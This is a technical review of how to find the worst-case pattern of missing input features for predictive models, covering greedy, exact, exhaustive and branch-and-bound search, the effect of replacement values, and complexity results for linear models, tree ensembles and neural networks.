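# Greedy search for the worst-case pattern of missing features

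## Missing features as an adversary's choice

A predictive model computes an output from a list of inputs, called features. Developers usually fit the model on complete records, but in use some features go missing because a sensor fails, a data feed runs late, or someone with an interest in the result withholds information. The loss of accuracy depends on which features are missing together. As the number of features grows, there are soon too many combinations to test, so evaluators search for one that does a lot of harm. Greedy search, a common shortcut, removes one feature at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduces accuracy most given those already removed.

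In *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) forecast the output of a wind plant in northern New York State from 15 minutes to four hours ahead. They use the three latest quarter-hourly measurements from each of eight neighbouring plants, which makes 24 features, and a weather-based production forecast, which they assume always arrives. Any of the 24 measurements may be missing because of an equipment fault, a delay or a cyberattack.

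Some notation helps. Call the features $x_1, \dots, x_p$, the model $f$ and the quantity to forecast $y$. A loss function turns each forecast error into a penalty, for instance the squared error, and the average penalty over a data set is the model's loss on it. A missing-feature pattern $\alpha$ is a list of zeros and ones, one per feature, in which $\alpha_j = 1$ marks feature $j$ as removed. The removal budget is the largest number of ones the pattern may contain. Since a model built for 24 numbers still needs 24 numbers, it receives a replacement value $r_j$ in place of each removed feature:

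$$x_j(\alpha) = (1-\alpha_j)\,x_j + \alpha_j\, r_j$$

Stratigakos and Andrianesis use zero for $r_j$. A pattern's damage is the increase in loss over the loss when every feature is present. The worst-case loss is the highest loss from any pattern within the budget. With 24 features and no limit on removals, there are about 16.8 million patterns.

Features that fail together should count as one feature in the adversary's budget. For example, if a single communication link carries all three readings from a plant, a budget of one should cover all three. In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) apply this to tables of personal and financial records. They group all the columns that preprocessing derives from the same original field and remove the whole group at once.

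### Why assume an adversary when the cause is a fault

The adversary is a modelling device, since nobody at the wind plant chooses which readings to lose. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) describe a game between two players. One builds a classifier, and the other deletes the features whose loss would hurt that classifier most. They prefer this to random deletion because a developer cannot know in advance which features will disappear, and any probabilities the developer assumes may be wrong.

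The average loss can depend heavily on those probabilities. Suppose each of the 24 readings is missing in 5 per cent of forecasts, independently of the rest, and the model's loss is 1 in ordinary conditions but 100 when all three readings from one particular plant are missing. Those three go missing together once in 8,000 forecasts, or about once in 83 days at one forecast every quarter of an hour, which adds roughly 0.012 to the average loss. If the three readings instead share a link, so that they fail together or not at all, each is still missing 5 per cent of the time, but the average loss is close to 6. The loss under the severe pattern is 100 in both situations, and an evaluator who measured only how often each reading goes missing could not tell the two situations apart.

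Globerson and Roweis ran a synthetic experiment in which one of 20 features carried much more weight than the others. They deleted that feature from the test data with varying probability, and the error of a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) rose with that probability. The average error in such a test is a weighted average of the error with the feature and the error without it, so a tester who guesses that deletion is rare will report an error close to the one on undamaged data.

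The worst-case loss does not require a guess at the failure probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss under any set of probabilities, provided that the failures stay within the budget. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, use this to argue that a classifier trained to withstand an adversary will also cope with non-adversarial faults. The bound is not guaranteed when failures exceed the budget, for example if a storm takes out nine feeds and the budget is three.

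Some budget is needed because an adversary free to delete every feature would leave the model with nothing to work from. Dekel and colleagues use a more flexible budget than a simple count of deleted features. They give each feature an importance value and cap the total value the adversary may remove, so deleting one important feature can use up as much of the budget as deleting several minor ones.

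Planning for the worst pattern is pessimistic, because that pattern might remove the newest reading from one plant and the oldest from another, a combination that an engineer wouldn't recognise as a likely fault. Stratigakos and Andrianesis warn that a model fitted to the worst case over a large set of patterns can become overly conservative. Someone who has years of reliable outage logs and cares about total cost over a year should probably consider the average case first. Fitting to the worst case is easiest to justify where the logs are short or a single bad forecast is expensive.

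### Lost, withheld or false

Dekel and colleagues give the example of an automatic diagnosis system. While building it, the developers run every medical test on every patient. Later patients are missing some results, because their insurance does not cover a test or a technical problem prevented it. Nobody is trying to fool the system, but the missing results are not random either, since everyone on the same policy lacks the same tests.

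A spam sender who leaves out the words a filter depends on is withholding features on purpose. For a given model and budget, the worst-case loss is the same whether a fault or an opponent removes the features. A well-informed opponent is more likely to cause that loss, because they search for the worst pattern, while faults produce it only by chance. Dekel and colleagues assume an adversary who has full knowledge of how the classifier works, as evaluators do when they test their own model.

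In corruption, the adversary also chooses a new value. For example, an attacker might report 80 megawatts from an idle plant. Contamination can do something similar by accident, as when a spoiled blood sample replaces a few test results with noise. If the values open to the attacker include the replacement value, corruption is always at least as harmful as removal, since the attacker could write that value in. Corruption is also harder to handle, because software can detect a gap and react to it, whereas a false reading within the normal range looks like any other reading.

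Many real faults leave a field stale or noisy rather than absent. Cenacchi and colleagues imitate these faults by moving a feature part of the way from its true value towards its replacement value, in steps of increasing severity. When a feature is removed entirely, the adversary cannot choose its replacement value, which somebody else has already fixed.

### What stands in for the missing value

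The value that replaces a missing feature is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what can go wrong. Zero is the simplest choice, and it is fairly neutral when the data are scaled so that zero is the average. In raw megawatts, however, a zero would mean that the turbines have stopped. Using the mean avoids this error but can still produce odd combinations, such as one plant at its yearly average while a gale has all its neighbours at full power.

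Carrying the last measured value forward is standard practice in the wind industry. Stratigakos and Andrianesis tested it with gaps of different lengths. When every gap lasted 15 minutes, this method did best, with errors close to those on complete data. It did considerably worse when a missing reading had an 80 or 90 per cent chance of staying missing in the next period (at 90 per cent, the average gap lasts two and a half hours). So with this replacement, the damage from a given pattern of zeros and ones depends on how old the last measured value is.

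The alternative is to retrain a separate model for each pattern, without the missing features. With no stand-in to distort the result, the damage reflects only the loss of information that the remaining features cannot supply. Stratigakos and Andrianesis consider this approach ideal but impractical, because the number of models grows exponentially with the number of features.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A linear model forecasts a plant's output as a weighted sum of the latest readings from plants A, B and C. With all three readings, it forecasts 64 megawatts, which is exactly right. The last three columns give the error in megawatts when only that column's reading is removed.

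| Plant | Weight | Reading now | Mean | Last value | Error with zero | Error with mean | Error with last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 80 | 40 | 78 | 24 | 12 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

If missing readings are replaced with zeros, A is the most damaging reading to lose. With means it is B, because that plant is having an unusually windy day, and with last values it is C, because the wind there has just picked up. A greedy search would therefore start from a different plant under each replacement method. Retraining might give yet another answer, because if A and B nearly always move together, a model refitted without A can rely on B and lose very little accuracy.

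Image classifiers show the same effect on a larger scale. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of photographs given to ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. Its predictions shifted towards mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. They changed quickly even when the squares least relevant to the original prediction were blacked out first, so the black squares themselves caused much of the harm. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

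They also tested LIME, a method that ranks the regions of an image by switching regions off and recording how the prediction changes. Across eight different fill colours for the switched-off regions, the top-ranked regions for ResNet-50 agreed only slightly more than random rankings would. This is a concern for greedy search, which also depends on removing something and measuring the response. Retraining the network on images with half the squares removed worked fairly well as a remedy. So did using a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out.

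The same problem arises in tables of data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied medical images, text and tables, and found that changing the replacement value did not consistently reduce the bias. XGBoost, a tree-based program with built-in support for missing entries, could show even more bias when they used that support, as it did on a breast cancer data set and on one of fetal heart recordings. Their own remedy, a small linear correction applied to the outputs of an otherwise unchanged model, reduced the bias consistently. Their measure tracks shifts in how often the model predicts each class when features disappear at random, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine how much of a given worst-case loss comes from the replacement value.

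Whether the bias spoils a worst-case test depends on the deployed system. If the camera software paints dead regions black, the crossword puzzle cases are real failures and belong in the worst-case loss. If it does something else, the search has measured a sensitivity to black squares that users will never encounter. The sensible default is to test with the value the deployed system will insert. If nobody knows that value yet, it is reasonable to follow Cenacchi and colleagues, who state their replacement values, treat their results as conditional on them, and check how the results change under other values.

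### One pattern for each input, or one for all

Globerson and Roweis describe an adversary that chooses either a different pattern for every input or a single pattern for the whole data set. The first version fits a spam sender, who can word each message differently, and a diagnosis system whose patients each have different data missing. When a camera has dead pixels, the same points are spoiled in every picture, so a single pattern is more suitable, as it is when a data supplier shuts down a feed. Stratigakos and Andrianesis apply one pattern to all the observations in a data set.

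Choosing one missing-feature pattern for all examples and choosing a separate pattern for each can give very different worst-case losses for the same model. Suppose one patient's diagnosis depends entirely on a blood test and another's entirely on a scan. Losing the crucial test raises a patient's loss from 0 to 10, and losing the other test changes nothing. With a budget of one missing test per patient, the worst shared pattern removes the same test from both patients, for an average loss of 5. The worst per-example patterns remove the blood test from the first patient and the scan from the second, for an average loss of 10. The per-example worst case is never lower than the shared one, because the adversary could always choose the same pattern for every example.

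The per-example figure therefore overstates the risk from a dead feed, and the shared figure understates the risk from a spammer. The kind of failure a shared pattern represents also depends on the period the data set covers. A pattern shared across one afternoon of wind forecasts represents an ordinary outage, but across a year it represents a feed that never came back.

### What a found pattern proves

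However an evaluator comes by a damaging pattern, whether through greedy search, a lucky guess or a tip from a maintenance engineer, one conclusion follows at once. Write $L(\alpha)$ for the loss under a pattern $\alpha$ that lies within the budget. The worst-case loss is the maximum over all such patterns, and $\alpha$ is one of them, so

$$\max_{\alpha'} L(\alpha') \ge L(\alpha)$$

If removing three readings raises a model's loss from 3 to 15, the worst-case loss is at least 15 for any budget of three or more, since a larger budget still permits the same three removals. This bound applies to the data and replacement values used in the measurement. A pattern chosen from thousands because it raised the loss most on one small sample may raise it less on fresh data, so it is worth measuring again there.

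For a classifier, the same reasoning gives an upper bound rather than a lower one on the flip budget, the smallest number of removals that changes the predicted class. If a search changes the class with four removals, the flip budget is at most four, but it could be two. Cenacchi and colleagues therefore present the count from their greedy procedure as the result of one path of removals, and say that it may overstate the true minimum.

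A search that finds no attack proves much less than one that does. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an attacker alters the examples from which software infers a program. When two alterations were allowed, an exact search over a limited pool of candidates found successful attacks in both groups of harder tasks, while greedy search found none in either. An evaluator who had only the greedy result would have had no sign that those attacks existed.

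## The worst pattern as a maximisation problem, and the models for which sorting solves it

For some models, an evaluator can find the worst pattern exactly and quickly, without trial and error. This depends mainly on how the model combines its features and on whether a single pattern must apply to the whole data set.

Take a trained model $f$ and a data set of $n$ examples, in which example $i$ has features $x_i$ and true outcome $y_i$. The worst shared pattern is the solution of

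$$\max_{\alpha \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \sum_j \alpha_j \le \gamma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\, f(x_i(\alpha))\big)$$

The set $\{0,1\}^p$ contains all lists of $p$ zeros and ones, so $\alpha$ ranges over every missing-feature pattern, and $\gamma$ is the removal budget. The vector $x_i(\alpha)$ is example $i$ with the replacement values filled in, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The model stays fixed during the search. Some features can never go missing, such as the calendar variables that Stratigakos and Andrianesis mention, and for these $\alpha_j$ stays at zero. The pattern with the highest loss also raises the loss the most above its value on complete data, since that value does not depend on the pattern.

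If the adversary may choose a separate pattern $\alpha_i$ for each example, the maximum moves inside the sum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\alpha_i}\ \ell\big(y_i,\, f(x_i(\alpha_i))\big)$$

Each $\alpha_i$ obeys the same budget. This is $n$ separate problems, and an evaluator can solve them one at a time.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_j$, adds up the products, and predicts class $+1$ if the total is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The margin is the total times the true class $y$, which is also $+1$ or $-1$, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right. Globerson and Roweis use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1-\text{margin})$, which is zero for any margin of 1 or more and rises by one for every unit the margin falls below 1.

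The margin is a sum of contributions $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$, one per feature. Setting feature $j$ to zero deletes $c_j$ from the sum and leaves the other terms alone:

$$\text{margin}(\alpha) = \sum_j c_j - \sum_j \alpha_j c_j$$

The hinge loss never falls when the margin falls, so the worst pattern is the one that removes the largest total contribution. With a budget of $\gamma$, the adversary removes the features with the $\gamma$ largest contributions, stopping early if no positive ones remain. No other choice removes a larger total, because each feature left in place contributes no more than any feature removed. Sorting the $p$ contributions therefore solves the problem exactly. The same argument works for any loss that never falls as the margin falls, including a count of errors.

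For example, let $w = (2, -1, 3, 0.5)$, $x = (1, 2, 1, -2)$ and $y = +1$. The contributions are 2, −2, 3 and −1, so the margin is 2.

| Features removed | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | −3 | 4 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1 and 4 | −2 | 3 |

The flip budget is one, since removing feature 3 alone changes the prediction. With a budget of two, the worst pattern removes features 3 and 1. Feature 2's contribution has the same absolute size as feature 1's, but it pulls the model towards the wrong class, so removing it helps the model. Ranking the features by absolute size would tie features 1 and 2 for second place, and an evaluator who broke the tie in favour of feature 2 would conclude that the prediction survives two removals. If $x_2$ were 2.5 instead of 2, feature 2 would rank second outright.

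The last row of the table shows why the budget should be a maximum. Globerson and Roweis's equations require the adversary to delete exactly the budgeted number of features. With a budget of three, the adversary therefore has to delete feature 4 as well, which raises the margin from −3 to −2. If the budget were a maximum, the adversary would stop after two deletions and the margin would stay at −3.

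Globerson and Roweis also show that an adversary gains nothing from partial removals. If each $\alpha_j$ can be any fraction between 0 and 1, with the fractions adding up to the same budget, the margin is still linear in $\alpha$, so half-removing two features never does more harm than fully removing the more important of them.

Sorting also works with replacement values other than zero. The contribution becomes $y\,w_j(x_j - r_j)$, the drop in the margin when $r_j$ replaces $x_j$. In the earlier example of three wind plants, where means replace missing readings, losing the readings from plants A and B causes shortfalls of 3 and 12 megawatts, which add up to 15 when both are missing. For a squared error, the adversary can push the forecast in either direction, so the evaluator sorts once for the largest upward shift and once for the largest downward shift, then keeps whichever gives the larger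 error.

Sorting stops working if the replacement value for one feature depends on what else is missing. If software estimates plant A's reading from plant B's, then losing B changes the replacement value for A, and the effect of losing both is no longer the sum of their separate effects. Retraining the model for each pattern causes the same problem, because the weights change with every removal.

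### One pattern for many examples

When the same pattern applies to every example, sorting can fail even for a linear classifier. The features that matter differ between examples, and a drop in the margin doesn't change the hinge loss if the margin stays at 1 or above. Suppose a model has three features, each with weight 1, and the data set has two examples of class $+1$, with contributions (3, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 8).

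| Features removed | Margin, example 1 | Margin, example 2 | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −2 | 8 | 1.5 |

Feature 3 is the only feature that does any damage when it alone is missing. It also has the largest total contribution over the two examples, 6 against 3 for each of the others. But the worst pair of features to lose does not include it. An evaluator who ranked the features by individual damage or by total contribution would therefore choose a pair that causes only a third of the worst-case loss.

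Finding the worst pattern is difficult in general because the total hinge loss is a convex function of $\alpha$, with a graph that curves upwards like a bowl. Convex functions are easy to minimise, since a point that no small step can improve on is the lowest point overall. Maximising one is much harder because it can have many separate peaks at the edges of the permitted region, and finding one peak doesn't reveal how high the others are. If the loss were linear in the margin, contributions would add up across examples and sorting the totals once would be enough.

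Globerson and Roweis write that the shared version does not seem efficiently solvable. They try every pattern when there are few enough, but in their experiments the budget often had to be around ten, which left too many patterns to try. Stratigakos and Andrianesis, who need a shared pattern for their wind forecasts, also call the maximisation hard and use greedy search instead.

A short construction shows that the shared problem is hard, which Globerson and Roweis do not prove. Suppose every example belongs to class $+1$ and has exactly two features equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, with no two examples using the same pair. All the weights are 1, so every margin is 2. Losing one of its two features lowers an example's margin to 1, which adds no loss, and losing both lowers it to 0, for a loss of 1. If each feature is drawn as a dot and each example as a line between its two dots, the total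 loss is the number of lines with both ends removed. If $\gamma$ features are removed, the loss can reach $\gamma(\gamma-1)/2$ only if the drawing contains $\gamma$ dots that are all joined to one another. Finding such a group of dots is the clique problem, so a fast way to find the worst shared pattern would also be a fast way to solve that problem.

The clique problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a yes answer can be verified in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

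### From single trees to neural networks

Most published results on other models concern a closely related question. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) consider models with yes-or-no features and ask whether changing at most $k$ of them can change the predicted class. They ask because the smallest such change is a useful explanation, which could tell a rejected loan applicant, for instance, what would have reversed the decision.

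*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that a set of features can explain a prediction in this way, within a given distance of the original input, only if there is an adversarial example (an altered input that changes the prediction) within that distance. When distance is the number of altered features, the smallest explanation and the smallest attack are the same size.

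Removing features differs from changing them freely in two ways. First, setting a feature to zero can switch it off but never on. Second, removing more features can undo the harm, because every removed feature must take its replacement value. With free changes, if changing some set of features can alter a prediction, adding features to the set never prevents this, because the added features may keep their original values. In the four-feature example above, removing feature 3 makes the prediction wrong, and removing feature 2 as well makes it right again.

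For a linear classifier, Barceló and colleagues also sort signed contributions, but they include features that are currently off and would do harm if switched on. For a single decision tree, which asks a series of questions about the features until it reaches a leaf with a prediction, they work upwards from the leaves. A leaf gets the value zero if it predicts the other class and infinity if it predicts the current class. Each question gets the lower of its two branches' values, after adding one to the branch that the feature's present value does not lead to. The value at the top of the tree is the smallest number of changes that alters the prediction, and the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree. To adapt it to removal, an evaluator closes off any branch that would require switching a feature on.

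Trees with numerical features need more care because the same feature can appear in several questions on the way to a leaf. The evaluator can go through the leaves and count the removals needed to reach each. Suppose plants A and B report 60 and 80 megawatts, and zero replaces a missing reading. A leaf that requires A below 20 and B above 50 can be reached by removing A's reading. A leaf that requires A between 10 and 20 can't be reached, because neither 60 nor 0 is in that range. The worst-case loss is the highest loss among the leaves that can be reached within the removal budget.

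Adding up the outputs of several models can leave the worst pattern easy to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, study ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single question. Each stump looks at one feature, so the ensemble's total output is a sum of functions $g_j(x_j)$, one for each feature. Their attacker can set a chosen feature to any value, so they find the largest fall in the score that each feature could cause and take the $\gamma$ largest falls. Removal can only set feature $j$ to $r_j$, so the fall is $g_j(x_j) - g_j(r_j)$. Sorting is exact for every model of this additive form, provided that the pattern can be chosen separately for each example.

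Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 stumps to withstand small changes to all features at once, then tested them against changes to a single feature. On a diabetes data set, every test patient was either misclassified already or could be misclassified by changing one feature. On images of handwritten ones and fives, 4.5 per cent were either misclassified already or could be misclassified by changing one pixel. The exact check took at most about 0.012 seconds per example. These error rates are upper limits on the error from removing one feature, as long as the replacement value is one the attacker could choose.

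Sorting relies on every removal using the same amount of the budget. Under the weighted budget of Dekel and colleagues, removals can use different amounts, so the adversary's choice becomes a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable load under a weight limit. Suppose the budget is 10. Removing one feature uses 6 and lowers the margin by 9, while removing either of two others uses 5 and lowers it by 7. The first feature gives the largest reduction, both in total and per unit of budget, but removing it leaves too little of the budget to remove another. Removing the other two together lowers the margin by 14. Wang and colleagues use the knapsack problem to prove that checking an ensemble of stumps becomes NP-complete when the budget limits, for example, the total size of the changes instead of their number.

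Finding the worst pattern for an ensemble of trees with two or more questions is hard even for a single example, for the same reason as finding a shared pattern. If each line in the drawing of dots and lines is replaced with a small tree that lowers the model's score only if both of its features are missing, the fall in the score is again the number of lines with both ends removed. Finding the worst pattern for a large ensemble of two-question trees therefore means solving the clique problem. Wang and colleagues credit Kantchelian and colleagues with the proof that checking tree ensembles against free changes is NP-complete. A single tree can contain interactions too, but it lays them all out as separate paths, one per leaf, whereas an ensemble can combine its trees' paths in exponentially many ways.

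The problem is at least as hard for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues prove this for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative total, using the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest dots such that every line has at least one chosen end. They build a network that predicts the positive class only if the features switched on form such a set, and start with every feature off. The smallest set of features that changes the prediction is then the smallest vertex cover. Their proof only switches features on, but reversing the roles of zero and one throughout the network turns every addition into a removal. Computing the flip budget under removal to zero is therefore also NP-hard.

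Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey such results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They list the smallest-change problem as NP-complete even for an ensemble of linear classifiers, although sorting solves it for each member alone. They also prove that approximation is hard when the objective is the distance between the model's output and a desired output, plus a penalty for the number of changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

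Artelt and colleagues minimise a penalised error whose best value can be close to zero, where even a small absolute gap gives a huge ratio. An adversary with a removal budget is maximising a loss, and a method with a poor ratio on the minimisation problem may still find a reasonably large share of the maximum loss. The result therefore does not establish a limit on how much of the worst-case damage a greedy search can find.

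### What hardness means for a model of fixed size

NP-hardness describes how the work grows over an infinite family of problems, not how long any particular one takes. The wind model has 24 features that can go missing, so an evaluator with enough computer time can test every pattern, whether $f$ is a linear formula or a deep network.

A small budget also limits the computation. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, point out that checking every set of up to $k$ features takes a number of model evaluations that grows roughly as the number of features to the power $k$. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but can still be too many evaluations when $k = 10$. They show that the problem is W[1]-hard for an ensemble with any number of small trees, which means that the exponent probably has to grow with $k$. The clique problem is also W[1]-hard, so the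 same is probably true of finding shared patterns for linear classifiers. If both the number of trees and their size are limited, however, the exponent need not depend on the budget.

Ordyniak and colleagues also find that a model can be easy to read but hard to attack optimally. Finding the smallest set of features that can change a prediction is NP-hard for a list of if-then rules, even though such a list looks no more complicated than a tree.

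Hardness results also describe the worst cases, and models trained on real data may be nothing like them. Wang and colleagues ran an exact solver on an NP-complete version of the problem for ensembles of 20 trees, and it took less than a tenth of a second per example on average. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces an exact method for tree ensembles that guarantees the smallest change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) compares several types of solver and finds that the best choice depends partly on how the ensemble combines the trees' votes.

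Artelt and colleagues suggest that users of explanations should often settle for a good answer instead of the best one. This is sensible for a loan applicant, who can act on a change that is slightly larger than necessary. It is riskier for someone testing robustness, because a search that misses the worst pattern makes the model look safer than it is. Because the problem is NP-hard, no method can be both exact and fast on every neural network or tree ensemble unless P = NP. Anyone offering a fast search for these models should either name the special structure it exploits or accept that it will sometimes miss the worst pattern.

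## What exhaustive search costs and how exact methods shorten it

Exhaustive search tries every missing-feature pattern within the removal budget and keeps the one with the highest loss. It works on any model, because the evaluator only has to run the model and record the result. With $p$ removable features and a budget of $\gamma$, the number of patterns is

$$N(p,\gamma) = \sum_{k=0}^{\gamma} \binom{p}{k}$$

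where $\binom{p}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features out of $p$. For 24 features and a budget of three, this gives 1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 = 2,325.

If the model takes one microsecond per input and the data set has 10,000 inputs, testing one pattern on the whole data set takes 10 milliseconds.

| Removable features | Budget | Patterns | Time for one input | Time for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
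| 24 | 3 | 2,325 | 0.002 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 24 | 5 | 55,455 | 0.06 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 24 | no limit | 16,777,216 | 17 seconds | 47 hours |
| 100 | 5 | 79,375,496 | 79 seconds | 9 days |

Finding the worst pattern for each input separately takes the computation for one input times the number of inputs. Finding the worst pattern shared by all inputs takes just as much, because each pattern's average loss depends on every input. A single exhaustive run gives both results, since it fills a grid of losses with one row per input and one column per pattern. The worst shared pattern is the column with the highest average, and the per-example worst case is the average of the row maximums.

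These times assume a fixed model. If the evaluator retrains the model for every pattern, at one minute each, the 2,325 patterns in the first row take 39 hours and the 55,455 in the second take more than five weeks.

### When the budget grows with the number of features

With $p$ features and a fixed budget of five, there are roughly $p^5/120$ patterns, so doubling the number of features multiplies the work by a little over 30. This growth is polynomial, but it becomes exponential if the budget is a fifth of the number of features.

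| Features | Patterns with a budget of 5 | Patterns with a budget of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68,406 | 68,406 |
| 50 | 2,369,936 | 13.4 billion |
| 100 | 79,375,496 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

At 10 milliseconds per pattern, the search in the last column takes 11 minutes with 25 features, about four years with 50 and more than 200 billion years with 100. Faster hardware doesn't help much. A computer ten times as fast can handle about 58 per cent more features in the same time if the budget stays at five removals, but only three more features if removals are unlimited.

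Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*). At one microsecond per set, checking them all would take about four weeks for a single image.

### Removing whole groups at once

The easiest way to shorten the search is to describe the failures more accurately. In the wind study, Stratigakos and Andrianesis simulate random outages separately for each of the eight plants. If an outage always removes all three of a plant's readings, there are eight groups to remove instead of 24 features. This leaves 256 patterns, and exhaustive search takes under three seconds instead of 47 hours. If at most three plants can fail, there are only 93 patterns, compared with 2,579,130 if an adversary can remove any set of up to nine readings.

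This grouping misses short outages. A feed that failed a few minutes ago has lost only its newest reading. If late readings are filled in once the feed returns, each plant has four possible states, with either no readings missing or its newest one, two or three missing. Eight plants with four states each give 65,536 patterns, which take 11 minutes to check.

Evaluators should group features by shared causes of failure, such as a common link or supplier, and not by how similar their data are. If an evaluator merges two plants that have similar winds but report over separate links, losing both uses only one unit of the budget, and the computed worst-case loss could be too high.

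The search is still exact within its groups, since it finds the worst pattern among all those the failure model allows. The evaluator has to justify that model separately.

### Stopping at the smallest set that changes the prediction

An evaluator who only wants a classifier's flip budget can test single removals first, then pairs, then triples, and stop at the first set that changes the predicted class. With 100 features and a flip budget of two, this takes at most 5,051 evaluations per input. The search uses only the model's predictions. It is no shorter than exhaustive search when the prediction is robust, because showing that no set of five or fewer features changes the class still takes all 79,375,496 evaluations.

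An evaluator can instead start with a large set of features whose removal changes the prediction, and put features back until every remaining removal is necessary. This gives a subset-minimal set, which may be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose that removing feature A alone changes the prediction, and so does removing B, C and D together, but removing only some of B, C and D does not. An evaluator who reaches B, C and D cannot put any of them back without undoing the change, and would report three removals when the flip budget is one.

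Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, use binary search to compute subset-minimal sets for models with many features, because checking the features one by one takes a solver call for each. They order the features and ask whether an attack exists when only the first half may change. They then keep halving the range until they find the feature at which the answer switches from no to yes. That feature belongs in the set, and they can discard everything after it before searching for the next one. For 784 pixels and a set of five, this takes around 50 calls instead of 784.

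The halving works only if the answer never switches from yes back to no as more removals are allowed. Removing an extra feature can reverse a change of class, so an evaluator who adapts the method to missing features must check whether removing at least one subset of the permitted features changes the class, not only whether removing all of them does.

### Discarding many patterns with one bound

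Branch-and-bound finds the worst pattern without evaluating most of the others. The evaluator picks a feature and splits the patterns into those that remove it and those that keep it. For each group, they compute an upper bound on the loss of its patterns. If the bound is no higher than the loss of a pattern they have already evaluated, they discard the group. Otherwise they split it again on another feature.

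For a linear classifier with a shared pattern, the per-example worst case supplies a bound. It is never lower than the shared worst case, and sorting computes it quickly. Take the earlier data set of two examples, with contributions (3, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 8) to the margin and a budget of two. Splitting on feature 3 gives these bounds:

| Group of patterns | Highest loss, example 1 | Highest loss, example 2 | Upper bound on average |
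|---|---|---|---|
| all | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| feature 3 removed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| feature 3 kept | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing features 1 and 2 gives an average loss of exactly 1.5, so no pattern that keeps feature 3 can give a higher loss. Patterns that remove feature 3 cannot give a loss above 0.5, so the search ends after evaluating one of the seven patterns. The savings grow with the size of the problem. With 100 features and a budget of five, discarding every pattern that removes one particular feature eliminates 3.9 million patterns.

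To compute such bounds, the evaluator needs the model's internal weights, or at least a reliable limit on how much its output can change. The search is slow when the bounds are loose. If every example has different crucial features, the per-example bound is far above the loss that any single pattern causes across all examples, so the evaluator has to keep splitting the set of patterns. In the worst case, branch-and-bound examines every pattern and computes the bounds as well. If it runs out of time, the worst-case loss still lies between the highest loss found so far and the highest remaining bound.

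For a neural network, a verifier can replace each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below its output. This produces a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the network's margin. Sorting finds the five pixels that can lower this function most. If the function is still positive after those pixels have lowered it as far as they can, no change to any five pixels can alter the prediction.

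When this bound is inconclusive, one of the methods in FocusBranch fixes a pixel as part of the changed set and computes a tighter bound for each choice of pixel. If it proves that no change involving pixel 12 works, it doesn't need to check pixels 12 and 40 together. Otherwise it fixes a second pixel, and so on. It adds pixels only in increasing order of position, so it doesn't test the same set twice. Sets of five that remain unresolved go to a mixed-integer solver.

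A verifier can also cover many sets with one bound by grouping pixels into blocks. A covering design is a collection of blocks chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the verifier proves that no change confined to a block of 20 pixels can alter the prediction, it has proved the same for all 15,504 sets of five pixels inside that block. Otherwise, it divides the block into smaller ones.

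Building covering designs takes a lot of time and memory. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduces the verifier CoVerD, which predicts the block sizes of several candidate designs and builds only the one it selects. FocusBranch also uses covering designs, and it estimates from samples which mixture of methods will be fastest for each image.

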